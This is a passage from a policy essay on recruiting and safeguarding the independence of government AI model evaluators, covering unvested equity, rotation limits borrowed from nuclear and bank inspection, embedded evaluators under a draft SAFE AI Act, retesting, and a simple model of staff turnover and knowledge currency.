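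Shares that an employee has been promised but doesn't yet own are harder to deal with. AI companies often pay researchers partly in shares that vest (become the researcher's property) over about four years. If a researcher is granted $4 million of shares and leaves for government after two years, half will have vested. She will lose the other $2 million, which is more than ten years' pay at AISI's top rate. She can't sell those shares before she resigns because she doesn't own them yet.

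The company could offer to let her equity keep vesting while she is away. It would then be paying her $1 million a year, several times her public salary, and could perhaps stop if she displeased it. US law generally forbids outside employers to top up a federal official's salary for her government work, and this arrangement would come uncomfortably close to breaking that rule.

Even vested shares cause problems while a company is private. Without a public market, the researcher may be able to sell only when the company arranges a sale or approves a buyer. An official who needs the company's permission to sell owes it a favour when they should be independent of it. A fair price is also hard to establish, and a generous one could amount to a gift. A blind trust, in which a manager invests the money without telling the owner how, doesn't help if the manager can't sell the shares and the owner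 knows the trust still holds them.

An agency could require an independent valuation on the day it appoints a researcher, and have the company or another investor buy her vested shares at that price within a few months. If no sale is possible, she could sign away any later gain, much as Hogarth did with Stability AI. She would still lose her unvested shares. The agency could compensate her, but $2 million would pay about ten other evaluators for a year. This safeguard will mainly deter people in the middle of a large grant, so an agency would do better to approach researchers just after their shares vest, or before they join a company.

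Recusal burdens the recruit less but deprives the agency of more expertise. If five companies develop the most advanced models, a tester who recuses herself from one can still work on the other four. But the one she avoids is probably her former employer, whose systems she knows best. The head of an evaluation body can't step aside so easily, because a decision about which dangers to test for affects every company.

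### Moving inspectors between sites

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations inspectors full-time at nuclear power plants. Each site has at least two resident inspectors, who have an office there, according to the NRC's *Resident Inspector*. They see the plant every day and hear about problems that might never appear in a report. They also spend years among the people they inspect, so the NRC limits how long they can stay.

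Inspectors long had to move to another plant at least every seven years. Commissioner Hanson wrote in *Notation Vote Response Sheet* (2025) that this made it hard to fill the posts and keep people in them. A forced move may also mean a new town, a new school for the children and a new job for a spouse, and the people it deters aren't necessarily those with the closest ties to industry. In September 2025 the commission raised the limit to ten years because it was still struggling to fill the posts (Safford, 2025, *Staff Requirements*).

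The commission told its staff to assess later whether the change had helped recruitment. In June 2026 the NRC also raised the limit to ten years at sites that process nuclear fuel and added guidance on objectivity (*Inspection Manual Change Notice 26-028*, 2026). Inspectors at these sites must now spend at least a week each year inspecting somewhere else. That week adds only a little independence, but it lets an inspector discover that something she had come to regard as normal isn't. A new inspector normally overlaps with the old one for about three months.

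Bank regulators use shorter limits on how long an examiner can stay at one bank. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises the largest US banks, adopted five-year rotation for examiners working inside them after it missed problems such as the "London Whale" trading losses at JPMorgan. Its head, Thomas Curry, said rotation would bring a "fresh and broader perspective" to each bank, according to Federal Financial Analytics' *OCC to Rotate On-Site Examiners at Biggest U.S. Banks*. Rotation may add to examiners' expertise as well as protect their independence, because an examiner who has seen several banks can recognise an unusual practice at the next one.

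A review by foreign regulators had recommended moving examiners out of the biggest banks altogether. American Banker's *Examiners in Residence Should Be Pulled Out of Megabanks* quotes Jonathan Fiechter, who led the review, as saying the drawback is that examiners would have to keep flying in to regions with only one large bank. The OCC kept some examiners on site but reduced their number.

Rotation works only if it covers the people who make the decisions. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), another bank regulator, rotated the examiners in charge of large banks but not the case managers who supervised those examiners, according to American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*. A manager could therefore oversee the same bank for many years while the examiners under her changed. However, there is little evidence that rotation makes supervision stricter.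 GAO recommends it based on a sensible argument rather than measured results, namely that it reduces any one employee's influence and limits close relationships.

### Government evaluators inside AI companies

The draft SAFE AI Act would bring resident inspectors to AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Two rival bills would leave testing to independent private organisations. Three members of the US House of Representatives published an outline of the SAFE AI Act in November 2026, and one of them, the Republican Celeste Maloy, said it would bring in "an outside set of eyes" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The Act isn't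 law, and most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed.

Embedded evaluators would be unusually well placed to stay current. They would see new models before the public did, along with the tools and methods that the company's researchers used. They could also learn which experiments had failed, whereas METR's visitors to OpenAI had only six days to find out such things. They would also get daily practice in skills that fade in a government office.

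They would also face most of the pressures that Kwak described at the banks. They would eat lunch with people who were richer and more admired than they were, and who might offer them a job. That job could pay several times their current salary, an opportunity that resident nuclear inspectors rarely have.

Ten years would be far too long for an evaluator to stay at one company. The nuclear and banking limits don't transfer directly, but two years would give her time to learn the company's systems and leave before she had spent most of her career there. If two evaluators served overlapping terms and one was replaced each year, one of them would always know the company. Each could also spend a few weeks a year testing a competitor's models. Most of the leading US companies have offices in the San Francisco area, so rotation would usually avoid the main drawback the NRC found, which was having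 to move house.

AI companies would have a different objection, which is that an evaluator who moved from one company to its closest competitor would know some of the first company's valuable secret methods. The government could forbid her to disclose them and could give her a few months at headquarters between companies, where she could help design tests, but she would still remember what she had learned. The companies might respond by showing evaluators as little as the law allowed, so the rules on confidentiality would affect what evaluators learned as much as the rules on access would.

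Embedded evaluators would still need colleagues outside the company to repeat some of their tests and decide what to do about the results. The government should pay and promote the evaluators, and the company should have no say in choosing them. Otherwise the arrangement would begin to resemble the one at Boeing.

### Checking the work

Rules about jobs, shares and rotation are meant to remove reasons for leniency. An agency can also check the work itself for leniency, without needing to know anyone's motives. These checks deter few good candidates but take staff time.

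At the OCC, staff who didn't carry out an examination review its findings before the bank receives them, according to GAO's *Big Bank Regulators at Risk of Influence* (2019). Some evaluation bodies could go further and have a second team repeat tests. Suppose one evaluator misses 30 of 100 serious problems in a model, and a second evaluator working independently would find 80 percent of those 30. Together they would miss six. But if the first evaluator missed 15 of the 30 because of an assumption both evaluators share, the second would miss those 15 too, plus three of the others, and together they would miss 18.

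Mixed teams address this weakness. An evaluator who came from a company might know where its safeguards usually fail, while a colleague from a university or the intelligence services might ask why nobody had tested something the company considered safe. The pairing also protects against cultural capture, which share sales and cooling-off periods do little to prevent. It doesn't work if one partner is so much more expert that her judgement always prevails.

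An agency can also check work after someone leaves. The FDIC has a policy of reviewing the papers of any examiner in charge who joins a bank she examined in the previous 18 months. GAO found that the FDIC had no process for finding out where departing staff were going, so it couldn't reliably tell when a review was due. An evaluation body could avoid this problem by asking departing staff to name their next employer and keeping full records of their tests. Evaluators would have a reason to test a future employer's models properly if they knew that someone might repeat their last year's work on those models.

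Records matter most for decisions not to act. In its report on the OCC, GAO recommended that examination teams document the internal discussions behind important decisions about a bank. The OCC disagreed with five of the report's nine recommendations. Writing down every argument can make people cautious and slow, but an evaluator who drops a planned test could explain why in two sentences.

Publishing methods and results lets people outside the agency find its mistakes and makes the work more attractive to researchers. An agency can publish how it ran a test, how many attempts it allowed and what it couldn't examine, while withholding the test questions and any details that would help attackers. A second agency with security clearance could check the withheld material.

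Repeating every test would double the work, while repeating a random fifth would add about 20 percent. A body that can barely test each new model once before release will be tempted to skip the second test, and if it does, it will have no way to know what it missed.

### How long evaluators should stay

Length of service affects both expertise and independence, and a simple calculation shows how. Imagine a body with 100 evaluators who each stay for *T* years, with arrivals spread evenly over time. Every recruit arrives with fully current knowledge, which then loses half its value every three years unless she refreshes it. The three years are an assumption, chosen to represent the most perishable skills, and faster than most of the measured rates of skill loss. The average currency of the staff is

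(1 − *e*^(−*dT*)) ÷ (*dT*)

where *d* is the rate of loss, 0.231 a year for a half-life of three years. The last column halves *d*, to represent evaluators who keep learning on the job.

| Length of stay | Leavers each year | Average currency, no learning | Average currency, with learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 50 | 80% | 89% |
| 5 years | 20 | 59% | 76% |
| 10 years | 10 | 39% | 59% |

A body whose staff learned nothing new on the job would have to replace half of them every year to keep their knowledge 80 percent current. If staff keep learning, those who stay for ten years are as current on average as those who stay for five without learning, so the body needs half as many recruits. Research time and hands-on testing can therefore partly replace turnover.

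The calculation treats a newcomer as fully useful on her first day, which favours short stays. If she instead spends her first year in training and contributes nothing, the averages without learning fall to 35 percent for two-year stays, 41 percent for five-year stays and 30 percent for ten-year stays, so five years becomes the best of the three. A shorter training period would move the best length back towards shorter stays.

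The model leaves out lasting skills such as statistics, which may improve over ten years while knowledge of current models declines. It assumes that the body can replace everyone who leaves with someone equally good, but a body that needs 50 recruits a year may have to lower its standards. It also leaves out the possibilities that the most capable people leave first and that one new technique suddenly makes years of knowledge obsolete.

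The number of staff leaving gives some idea of their independence, which the formula also leaves out. If staff stay for two years, half of them are in their last year at any time, compared with a tenth if they stay for ten. Some of the research on leniency found that people were most lenient shortly before moving to industry. Rapid turnover would make the staff's expertise more current, but more of them would be looking for their next job.

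### Different rules for testers, supervisors and leaders

Testers need the knowledge that goes out of date fastest, and an evaluation body has to recruit more of them than other staff, so it should be most careful about deterring them. Terms of three to five years would suit most testers, with the option to renew for those who keep their skills current through research. They should sell any shares in a company before testing its models, or work on other companies' models if they can't sell. They should also report job talks with a company as soon as these begin, and stop testing its models that day. A long ban on joining AI companies would deter too many testers, and repeating some of their work is a better safeguard. Blind retests of a random sample, and a review of a tester's recent work if she joins a company she has tested, would catch much of what a ban is meant to prevent.

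Supervisors decide when a model has been tested enough and which planned tests to drop. A second team can repeat a completed test, but it may never learn about one that a supervisor cancelled. Supervisors therefore need stricter personal rules than their staff. They should have to record their reasons, switch assigned companies every two or three years, and perhaps wait six months, with pay, before joining a company whose tests they oversaw. They can stay at the agency for ten years if they spend part of each year doing technical work, because their experience of earlier models and companies is worth keeping and their testers can fill gaps in their knowledge of current techniques.

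Leaders should face the strictest rules on shares and later jobs, because they choose which dangers the body examines, and nobody can check that choice by rerunning a test. Recusal would leave a leader unable to do much of her job, so she should instead sell her shares before she starts, on terms like Hogarth's. After she leaves, she should wait a year on full pay before joining a company the body has tested. These rules will put off some excellent people, but they apply to only a handful of posts, and a director needs to know the latest tools less than a tester does.

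The body would lose more if the rules drove away a famous researcher whom younger researchers want to work with. If she owns shares in a company the body tests, it could still hire her as a scientific adviser, give her no authority over that company's tests, and leave the final decisions to someone who owns no shares in it.
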